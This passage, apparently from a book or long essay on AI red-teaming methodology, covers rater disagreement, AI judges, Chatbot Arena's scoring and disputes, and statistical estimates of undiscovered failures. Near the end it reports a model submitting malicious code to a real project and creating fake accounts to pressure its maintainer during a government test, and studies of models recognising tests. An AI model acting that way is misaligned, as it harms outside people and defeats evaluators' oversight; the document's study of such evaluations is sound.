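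Across all 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found that combinations of rater characteristics mattered, so looking at gender or ethnicity alone could be misleading. For example, ethnicity and gender together had strong effects for South Asian and East Asian women. Some groups were very small (only ten raters were Indigenous), so an organiser shouldn't use these results to predict how any particular person will vote.

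One strict rater can also look like a cultural difference. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of automated red-teaming in several languages and places, measured agreement between two human reviewers and an AI judge. Kappa was 0.96 for the American sample and 0.65 for the Indian one. But one Indian reviewer agreed perfectly with the AI judge, while the other was very cautious about calling an attempt successful.

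Removing unreliable raters can cause the opposite problem. Homan's team treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign of carelessness. They examined each person's answers before removing anyone, which was sensible because an automatic rule could have removed people who sincerely held a minority view.

### AI judges

Researchers increasingly use AI judges, which are much cheaper than people. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging program.

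The researchers then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The simplest only looked for phrases that signal a refusal. Three others were programs trained to recognise harmful text, and four were versions of a chatbot with different instructions. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand, following a written guideline.

The human labels showed no real difference in success rate between Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). But one automated judge made Llama 2 look weaker (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), and another made Llama 3 look weaker (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2).

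One judge favoured Llama 3 because it failed to flag many of that model's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. The other favoured Llama 2 because it flagged Llama 3's refusals, apparently for mentioning bombs.

Some of the judges also checked for different things. If a user asks for fake news and the model writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car, the model has complied, but nobody is likely to believe the story. A judge that checks only for refusals counts this as a failure of the model, but one that checks for likely harm may not.

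The cutoff for counting a success can affect the success rate as much as the choice of judge. With the same scores on a 1 to 5 scale, counting 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

High overall agreement can hide these problems. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, or 89%, but nearly all of those were harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers the researcher had labelled harmful.

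When failures are rare, kappa can be low even though judges agree on almost every answer. Suppose two judges each call 2% of answers harmful and agree on 97% of answers. Chance alone would produce about 96% agreement, so kappa is only 0.23. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which used a panel of five AI judges to sort requests, therefore reports plain agreement beside kappa for collections where almost everything falls into one category. Organisers of public events should do the same, and also report how often judges agreed on the answers that at least one of them called harmful.

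AI judges still work well when the difference between attacks is large. Wan's team tested a second, much more effective attack, and all eight judges ranked it far above the first. The study is limited because one person supplied all the human labels, and both the models and the judges are fairly old. Newer judges should make fewer obvious mistakes, such as flagging refusals, but someone will still need to tell them whether a joke counts as harmful.

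The instruction experiment used one AI judge and one cutoff. Another judge might have given quite different success rates. The comparisons between instructions are more reliable, provided that the judge made similar mistakes with all of them.

### Why judging harm differs from naming a bird

A bird in a photograph belongs to a species whether or not the reviewers can tell which one. Reviewers may disagree because the photograph is blurred or they lack experience, but a better photograph, an expert or a DNA test can often settle the matter. Ornithologists sometimes change their minds about where one species ends and another begins, but they can publish an agreed list of species for everyone to use.

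Some disagreements about chatbots are about facts. A pharmacist, for example, can usually judge better than a volunteer whether a dose of medicine is dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues found that some of their workers had asked for technical information, such as how to build a bomb, but may not have had the expertise to judge whether the answers were useful. An organiser can solve this problem by finding the right expert.

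But two people may agree on every fact of the lynching conversation and still disagree about whether the answer was acceptable. They may care about different things or have different ideas about who could be hurt. Another expert wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is partly about values.

Analysts of bird surveys try to remove the effect of who was counting, because they want to know about the birds. If analysts removed every difference between people rating how harmful AI answers are in the same way, they would treat a minority's views as errors, even if its members were the people the answers were most likely to hurt.

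### A tighter rule or a spread of verdicts

One solution is to write a more precise rule. For *JailMeter* (2026), a method for judging red-team results, three people applied a precisely defined criterion to 100 examples and reached a kappa of 0.86. In Wan's experiment, the AI judge that came closest to the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81, gave yes-or-no verdicts under stated criteria. With a precise rule, volunteers also know what to look for, and another team can repeat the work.

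High agreement shows that raters can apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still be wrong. Under a rule that fiction never counts as harmful, raters will agree that a cruel story is harmless, even if many readers would find it harmful. Whoever writes the rule makes that judgment for everyone. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets. They argue that the choice of prompts, categories and measures shapes what counts as harm, and that practitioners tend to overlook who is using a system and in what setting.

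The alternative is to report the spread of verdicts. An organiser would report that 61 of 104 raters called the lynching conversation unsafe, and show how the answers differed between groups, rather than simply labelling it "unsafe". For a whole model, the organiser could publish the percentages of conversations that at least a fifth, at least half and at least four-fifths of raters called harmful. Readers could then see whether a high failure rate came from answers that nearly all raters objected to or from answers that divided them.

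This takes a lot of work. The 104 raters in DICES gave 36,400 verdicts on only 350 conversations, or about 1,200 hours of rating at the median time of two minutes per verdict. *SimBench* (2025) uses the larger DICES set to test whether AI models can imitate the range of human answers, but even a model that did this well would need to be checked against real people on new kinds of conversation.

A company that collects a spread of verdicts also has to decide whether an answer that 40% of people find harmful is acceptable. STAR's cheaper compromise is to have a third rater judge the disputed conversations, while keeping the original verdicts and the reasons for them.

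A precise rule seems better for questions of fact and clear prohibitions, such as revealing a user's password, while collecting a range of judgments seems better for insults, stereotypes and sensitive jokes. Organisers can use both in the same event by applying a published rule to every report, then asking a large, varied group to judge a random sample of the reports the rule doesn't settle.

If the same people judge two versions of a chatbot without knowing which is which, much of the difference between raters will cancel out in the comparison, as it does between testers. It won't cancel out if the versions fail in different ways. If the old version insults users and the new one makes false claims instead, a rater who minds insults but not false claims will prefer the new version, and another rater may reasonably prefer the old one.

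## Chatbot Arena and its unpaid voters

A judge who compares two answers only has to decide which is better, not where harm begins. Arena, a website once called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, has collected such comparisons from the public since 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous AI models side by side, and votes for the better answer or calls a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

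Chatbot Arena has far more unpaid evaluators than any of the public red-teaming events, and its operators have published much of their method. But it is not a red-teaming exercise, because most visitors aren't trying to make a model fail.

### From research project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site and turned it into a company in April 2025. The company took its present name in January 2026. That month, LMArena (2026) announced $150 million of new funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June. This revenue comes from AI developers and other companies, which pay for detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users.

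Estimates of the site's size vary. Constantin mentions more than 10 million comparisons, while Sacra, an investment research firm, counts 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by June 2026, with 10 million visitors a month. By Sacra's figures, visitors cast one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although some conversations involve only one model and so offer nothing to compare.

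Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* describes the arrangement as a trade in which visitors use the models for free and evaluate them in return. Developers test unreleased models on the site under codenames. Arena also uses the votes in Max, its tool for sending each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well.

### Turning votes into scores

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength. The chance that A beats B is

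strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A should win three-quarters of the votes. Arena converts strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which the same formula becomes

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^−0.25), or about 64%, of votes against the lower-scored model. A computer finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. We can also use these scores to compare models that have never been paired in a vote. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win about 76% of votes against C.

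A score measures only how a model compares with others on the list, not whether it is good or safe. The predictions depend on the gaps between scores, so adding 50 points to every score would not change them. If both answers to a medical question are dangerous, one of them can still win the vote.

The top models' scores are close. In the third week of November, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings report from the Chinese news site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and the tenth-placed model with 1,501. With a 26-point lead, the top model should win only about 54% of votes against the tenth. In early September, IT之家 listed the leader at 1,507 ± 5 points and the runner-up at 1,505 ± 4, so nobody could be sure which was ahead. Arena now publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold.

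Uneven numbers of votes cause another difficulty. University of Michigan researchers (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had the same number of comparisons, and that Glicko, a system from e-sports, was more consistent. To correct for uneven votes, Arena has given less weight to frequent comparisons since July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. BTO similarly gives less weight to regions with many surveyed squares. Both weightings make estimates less precise.

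### Style control

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long and neatly formatted rather than because it is right. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate these effects by adding style to the Bradley–Terry calculation, much as bird analysts add a term for the observer. They included the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For length, they used

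(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

This gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

Suppose that A leads B by 70 points and usually writes answers twice as long. If doubling the length adds 50 points, as estimated from all the votes, A's lead after style control is 20 points. A should then win about 53% of votes against an equally long answer from B, instead of 60%. The calculation works because lengths vary from one prompt to the next. If A's answers were always twice as long as B's, it would be impossible to tell from votes between those two models how much of A's lead came from length and how much from quality.

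The correction changed the rankings, and length had a much larger effect than formatting. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the leading version of GPT-4o.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. In 2026 Arena also began to turn some ordinary chats into comparisons. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to, and it added a term for each bias.

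Li and colleagues warn that their evidence is observational. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so correcting for length may take away credit the model deserves. They hoped to run randomised trials. One simple design would show voters a long or a short version of the same answer, chosen at random.

### Who votes, and on what

Style control can't correct for who visits the site. Suppose that programmers prefer model A 60% of the time and everyone else prefers model B 60% of the time. If programmers cast 70% of the votes, A wins 54% of them. If programmers are only 20% of all chatbot users, A would win 44% in a representative sample, and the ranking would reverse. Weighting the votes could correct this if Arena knew which voters were programmers and what share of all chatbot users are programmers. But visitors don't have to register, and there is no agreed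 count of chatbot users by occupation.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the site, says that its users lean towards developers. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The questions also change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that is good at Russian could therefore climb the rankings without improving, just because more people were asking questions in Russian.

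Arena partly deals with this by publishing separate rankings for different languages and for eight groups of occupations. A lawyer can look at the results for legal prompts, although the people who wrote those prompts may not be lawyers.

Style control also doesn't show whether voters can tell a true answer from a pleasing one. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to assess deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Wu and Aji then replaced the single overall verdict with separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy. *Style Over Substance* reports that this significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations but not the crowd workers'. An organiser probably can't solve the problem just by adding an accuracy box to the form.

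Unlike these crowd workers, Arena's voters write their own questions. A programmer who asks for code can run it before voting, but someone who asks about a symptom usually does so because they don't know the answer. Since November 2025 Arena has had an "Expert" leaderboard, based on the 5.5% of prompts that are most specific and need the most reasoning. It doesn't select voters for proven expertise.

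### Private tests and unequal data

Singh and colleagues' main complaint was that a few large companies had unfair advantages. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies had tested many versions of a model in private and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions on the main site in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories.

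Choosing the best of several scores biases the result upward, even if the versions are identical. If each score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, the best of ten identical versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

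The companies also received unequal amounts of data. Models from Google and OpenAI took part in an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the comparisons, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in 34% of comparisons, but no model from the small company Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it, so more appearances give it more examples of what voters ask.

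Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. This matters if the questions change, because a retired model's score depends on old questions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models, one of which usually lost to a rival on one kind of task and beat it on another. Retiring that model before the second kind of task became common changed the ranking of all four.

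### Arena's reply

Arena disputed many of these points. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test several versions, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It also said that large companies submitted more versions because they developed more. Singh and colleagues' evidence doesn't rule this out, but letting every developer test several versions still helps the companies that have the most versions.

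The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, though elsewhere their paper gives about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 identical versions should exceed the average by a little over twice that.

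Arena also says that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If 3,000 lucky votes have raised a score by 11 points and 9,000 new votes follow, the excess falls to about 3 points. But new votes correct only for luck, so a version that suits Arena's voters better than the others will keep its advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit, because developers learn which of their models people prefer. The public benefits only if other people want the same things as Arena's voters.

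The argument over open models was partly about definitions. Arena said open models accounted for 40.9% of its comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to its critics. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Including other downloadable models brings Singh and colleagues' total to about 39%.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It now publishes a list of retired models. Since September 2025, it has also marked the scores of models tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, testing of a public model can't stop once it has begun. But developers may still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time.

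### Votes cast in bad faith

Anyone who works out which model wrote an answer can also vote for a favourite regardless of quality. Researchers reported in early 2025 that a few hundred rigged votes could distort the rankings.

Arena's main defence is hiding the models' names until after the vote. It also discards conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model identify itself, which removes less than 4% of votes, and limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10%. Since September 2025 it has excluded votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal, an approach similar to Nelder's test of the Hastings records. This filter may also exclude honest people with unusual tastes.

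### A very large set of bird lists

Arena's data resemble semi-structured bird lists. Visitors choose what to ask, as eBird's users choose where to go, and the site records each vote's context, including the prompt, both answers and their order on the screen. Analysts can use these records to correct for answer length or position. But Arena has no equivalent of BTO's random squares, so its tens of millions of votes may give a very precise estimate of the preferences of an undefined group.

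Arena's design is better than that of bird surveys in one respect, because its software picks two models at random and both answer the same prompt from the same person. A voter who is hard to please therefore affects both models equally, whereas two bird lists usually differ in place, time and observer. The random choice makes comparisons between models fair for the people who vote and the questions they ask, but it doesn't make those people or questions typical.

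Arena could borrow the idea behind eBird's expertise scores by giving regular voters a few questions with known answers. It could then report whether people who recognise factual errors rank the models differently from people who don't.

A preference vote also differs from a bird record in what it counts. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards based on such votes measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. This is a fair criticism of the original leaderboard, but Arena has added others. Since June 2026 it has ranked AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, by signs such as how often users have to correct them. In October it added an Alignment Index, which covers unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task.

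These newer measures are closer to red-teaming. Two of the agent scores soon needed a better denominator. One measured how quickly an agent recovered after a failed computer command. It used only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so an agent that never failed got no credit. In October 2026 Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command. The other had measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to succeed. Arena now assesses every turn that it can judge. Like complete bird lists, both new scores include the times when there was nothing to report.

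### Companies that train for the test

Developers want a high place on Arena because it brings publicity, and they can train their models to get one, whereas birds don't change their behaviour to improve their position in a survey.

Meta did this with Llama 4. The version that scored well on Arena was not the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version and now requires any developer that offers a model early to confirm in writing that the release version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

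A developer can also train the public version to please voters. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that AI models can rank higher on Arena by exploiting preferences for lists, bold text and emojis. It also found that biased examples could create a strong preference for such formatting even when they made up less than 1% of a training set.

To estimate how useful Arena's data are, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, varying the share of its training data that came from Arena conversations. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts that Arena's users had written, and had another AI model choose the winners. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

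| Share of training data from Arena | Comparisons won | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while the exam scores fell slightly. Arena replied that a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge is not the same as its live site. Singh and colleagues point out that the two produce very similar rankings, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation is for models in general, and may not hold for one trained on this kind of prompt. The drop in exam scores doesn't rule out a real improvement, because a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model has become better at answering people's questions. The experiment is good evidence that the data help a model with Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show how many points a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

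New questions from the public offer less protection than one might expect. Singh and colleagues examined about 197,000 prompts that reached Cohere through Arena and found that roughly a fifth were repeats or close variants of others. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the following month. A developer with a large collection of recent prompts therefore has a good idea of what users will ask next.

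A related concern is that Arena earns some of its income from companies it ranks. This doesn't show that it favours them, and outsiders can check part of its work using its published code and data. But by Greenwood's standard for the BTO, readers should also be able to see how much each company pays.

Red-teaming organisers face the same problem when they share their results. A developer needs the transcripts to fix the failures volunteers found, but once it has trained on them, the same prompts no longer give a fair estimate of how often the next version fails. An organiser could give the developer a random half of the prompts and keep the rest secret. If the new version does much better on the shared half than on the secret half, the difference suggests how much of the improvement is specific to the shared prompts. The secret half would have to come from tests on a system the developer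 doesn't run, because otherwise the developer could read the prompts in its logs.

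## Estimating the failures nobody has found

A developer can fix every failure that volunteers report and still release a model with failures the volunteers missed. The reports contain some information about how many they missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they have identified every insect in their traps and want to know how many species they didn't catch.

A failure that 40 testers report is little help in estimating how many remain undiscovered, because it was never likely to escape notice. Failures that only one or two testers report are more useful. If there are many of them, testers have probably missed others that were just as hard to find.

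In 1943 the statistician Ronald Fisher and two colleagues used counts of rarely caught species to study the unseen part of an animal population. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted later applied the idea to Shakespeare's vocabulary, treating each distinct word as a species. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in his known works.

### The chance that the next report is new

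Alan Turing developed a simple estimate of the chance of seeing something new while working on the German Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a straightforward justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. The following argument gives the same result.

Suppose a red-teaming exercise produces 200 genuine reports of 60 distinct failures. Testers report 20 of the failures once, 10 twice, and the other 30 a total of 160 times.

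Pick one of the 200 reports at random and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been new only if none of the other 199 described the same failure. That is true of 20 reports, so the chance is 20 in 200, or 10%. If testers keep searching in the same way, report number 201 is in almost the same position. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore

chance that the next report is new ≈ f1 ÷ n

where f1 is the number of failures reported once and n is the number of reports.

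To estimate the chance per conversation instead, the organiser also has to count the conversations in which nothing went wrong. If the 200 reports came from 4,000 conversations, with no more than one failure in each, the next conversation has a 0.5% chance (20 ÷ 4,000) of revealing a new failure.

### A minimum number of failures

The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimate of how many species are missing, which ecologists call Chao1. To see how it works, imagine N failures that are all equally hard to find, and let λ be the average number of reports each one attracts. If reports arrive independently, the usual formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution) gives these expected numbers:

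- failures that nobody reports: N × e^−λ
- failures reported once: N × λ × e^−λ
- failures reported twice: N × λ² × e^−λ ÷ 2

Squaring the number reported once and dividing by twice the number reported twice leaves N × e^−λ, the number that nobody reports. So

failures missed ≈ f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

where f2 is the number of failures reported twice. In the example this is 20² ÷ (2 × 10) = 20. Adding the 60 known failures gives a total of about 80.

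In practice, some failures are much harder to find than others, so the true number is higher than the formula gives. Suppose 40 failures get an average of one report each, and another 100 get an average of only 0.05. Testers should miss about 15 of the easier failures and 95 of the harder ones. But the harder ones add only about five failures to f1 and almost none to f2, so the Chao1 estimate of the number missed would be about 25 instead of 110. This is why ecologists treat Chao1 as a lower bound.

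In the original example, testers have missed at least a quarter of the failures, but only 10% of further reports would describe a new one, because each missed failure is rare. Neither figure measures how serious the missed failures are.

### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species", applied these methods to fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds millions of automatically generated inputs to a program to see whether any cause an error. Böhme treated each input as a captured animal and each path through the program's code as a species. If no input has caused a crash so far, any input that does must follow a new path. The chance of finding a new path is therefore an upper limit on the chance of finding a crash.

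One of his examples is a fuzzer called AFL testing libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | About 5,100 |
| Paths followed once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths followed twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
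| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

New paths had become much rarer by the end of a full day, but AFL's normal display would have suggested that discoveries were speeding up. It shows how long ago AFL found the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the half-day mark and 31 seconds at the full-day mark.

The estimates were a sensible guide, but they were not very accurate. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,400 paths and the 24-hour figures about 5,200. After a week AFL had found 5,392 and was finding hardly any more. So the 12-hour estimate was probably much too high, even though Chao1 is meant to be a lower bound, and the 24-hour estimate was too low. After a day AFL had found at most 95% of the paths, not the estimated 98%.

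Böhme also ran ten tests of 100 hours on each of six programs. The estimated number of paths came within 10% of the reference value in 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. In the first few hours, the estimate for one video program was more than six times too high.

The reference value was itself an estimate, made after 100 hours, because nobody knew the true totals. For libxml2, which reads structured text files, AFL had found an average of 6,672 paths after 48 hours. Chao1 estimated that this was 67% of the total, which implies about 9,900. When Böhme ran the tests for 800 hours, they found an average of 10,846 paths.

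Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is less than 1/n, where n is the number of reports. With 200 reports, the typical error could therefore be as large as 7 percentage points, so the 10% in the red-teaming example is only rough. With 20,000 reports, it would be at most 0.7 points.

### Testing that learns as it goes

Both formulas assume that the chance of finding each species stays the same. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reached new code and tries variations on them. In one run on libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 2,000, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. Such a jump can occur when a fuzzer happens to find a special value that lets it reach a whole new section of the program. Similarly, a red-teamer who discovers a new kind of role-play may then find a whole family of failures.

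Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the older estimators substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer learns, and they proposed new estimators that account for the learning. An engineer who relies on the older ones may stop testing much too early. Volunteers learn too, probably less predictably than a fuzzer, so an organiser can't simply apply the same correction.

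The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high, because a single input often reaches many new parts of a program at once. Lee and Böhme (2025) show this with an invented example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. The hundredth run enters a rarely used region, which brings the number of parts reached only once to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives an estimate above 10, although a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one of those parts. Three of the 100 runs did, so their estimate is 3%.

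On eight real programs, this correction cut the typical error to a fifth of what it had been. A tester who stopped when the old estimate fell below a chosen level would have wasted seven times as much time as one using the new estimate. The correction suits red-teaming because one successful trick can produce several failures in the same conversation. If the 20 failures reported only once came from 12 of the 4,000 conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation reveals something new falls from 0.5% to 0.3%.

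### Forecasting failures before they happen

Good–Turing gives an estimate of zero if testers have found no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method that can still make a forecast. A model that nearly always refuses a request may still comply once in a million tries, so the researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer to each test request instead of waiting for one to appear. They then used the ten riskiest requests to forecast how risky the worst request would be in a much larger set.

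The forecast assumes that the trend across smaller samples continues in larger ones. Suppose that the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in 10^6 tries and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests should succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

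Jones and colleagues tested this on AI-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their tests of the worst request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer who saw no failures in 900 tries would otherwise have very little basis for an estimate.

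The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and the researchers did not include attackers who change their approach after a refusal. A forecast from volunteers' prompts would therefore describe what more volunteers of the same kind might find. To make this forecast, the organiser would need access to the model's probabilities or enough money to rerun each prompt many times.

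*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a refined version of Good–Turing to estimate how many theorems a language model has learned that have not yet appeared in its output.

### What counts as one failure

Ornithologists have an agreed list of species, but red-team organisers have to decide for themselves when two reports describe the same failure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which adapts Good–Turing to machine-learning systems in use, treats defining the equivalent of a species as a key step. The choice can determine the answer. Here are three ways of grouping the same 200 reports:

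| Grouping | Distinct failures | Reported once | Reported twice | Chance that the next report is new | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category of harm | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| Kind of mistake | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10% | 80 |
| Exact request | 150 | 120 | 20 | 60% | 510 |

None of these is wrong, but an organiser who wants to look thorough could choose broad categories after seeing the reports. It would be better to publish the grouping rule before the event, have two people apply it separately, and give estimates under both a broader and a narrower rule.

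Mistaken reports also inflate the estimates, because different people seldom make the same mistake, so most mistaken reports appear only once. If reviewers find that ten of the 20 failures reported once are not failures, the estimated chance of finding a new failure falls to about 5% and the estimated minimum total falls to 55. Reviewers therefore need to finish checking the reports before anyone calculates an estimate.

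### Testers who copy each other

Suppose ten of the failures reported once become popular and another tester copies each of them. The 210 reports now include ten failures reported once and 20 reported twice. The chance that the next report describes a new failure appears to fall from 10% to 5%, and the estimated minimum total falls from 80 to about 63, although nobody has searched anywhere new.

A prize for original finds has the opposite effect. Testers won't report a failure they know is already on the list, so too many failures are counted as reported only once. The organiser could avoid both problems by having testers work separately at first and basing the estimate only on reports from that period. The testers could share ideas afterwards.

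Even if testers work independently, an estimate based on their reports covers only failures they are able to find. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a net, which won't catch anything smaller than its mesh. If all the volunteers write in English, their reports contain no information about failures that occur only in Tamil.

### Models that change during the exercise

If a developer fixes each failure as soon as someone reports it, nobody can report it again. 200 reports would then describe 200 different failures, and Good–Turing would give a 100% chance that the next report will describe a new failure. The fixes may also introduce failures that earlier testers could not have found.

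Organisers should keep one version of the model running until the event ends, while the developer can fix a separate copy. If the running version must be fixed urgently, they should restart the counts for the new version, because combining the counts would give an estimate that describes neither version.

### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models may behave better when they suspect that someone is testing them.

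In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

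*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios for AISI. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of this large drop came from better behaviour and how much from models recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2% of runs, but newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

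If a model fails only when it does not detect a test, and it always detects the red-teaming exercise, testers will never see the failure, however many volunteers they recruit. The failure will not be counted in f1 or f2, the numbers of failures seen exactly once and exactly twice, so no estimate based on them can correct for it.

Suspicion can also make failures more common. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, partly because in the original incident Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated when they were real people.

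These experiments involved agents working on long hacking tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about volunteers chatting with a model. Volunteers' untidy conversations may look less like a test than a researcher's script does, but an event's standard instructions and repeated tasks could still reveal that it is a test. Careful design can make a test harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated workplace that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish from real use.

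An organiser can check whether the model recognised a test by copying some finished conversations and asking it what they were for. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough. When AISI asked Mythos 5 directly, it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases, far more often than it had raised the possibility unprompted.

### When to stop searching

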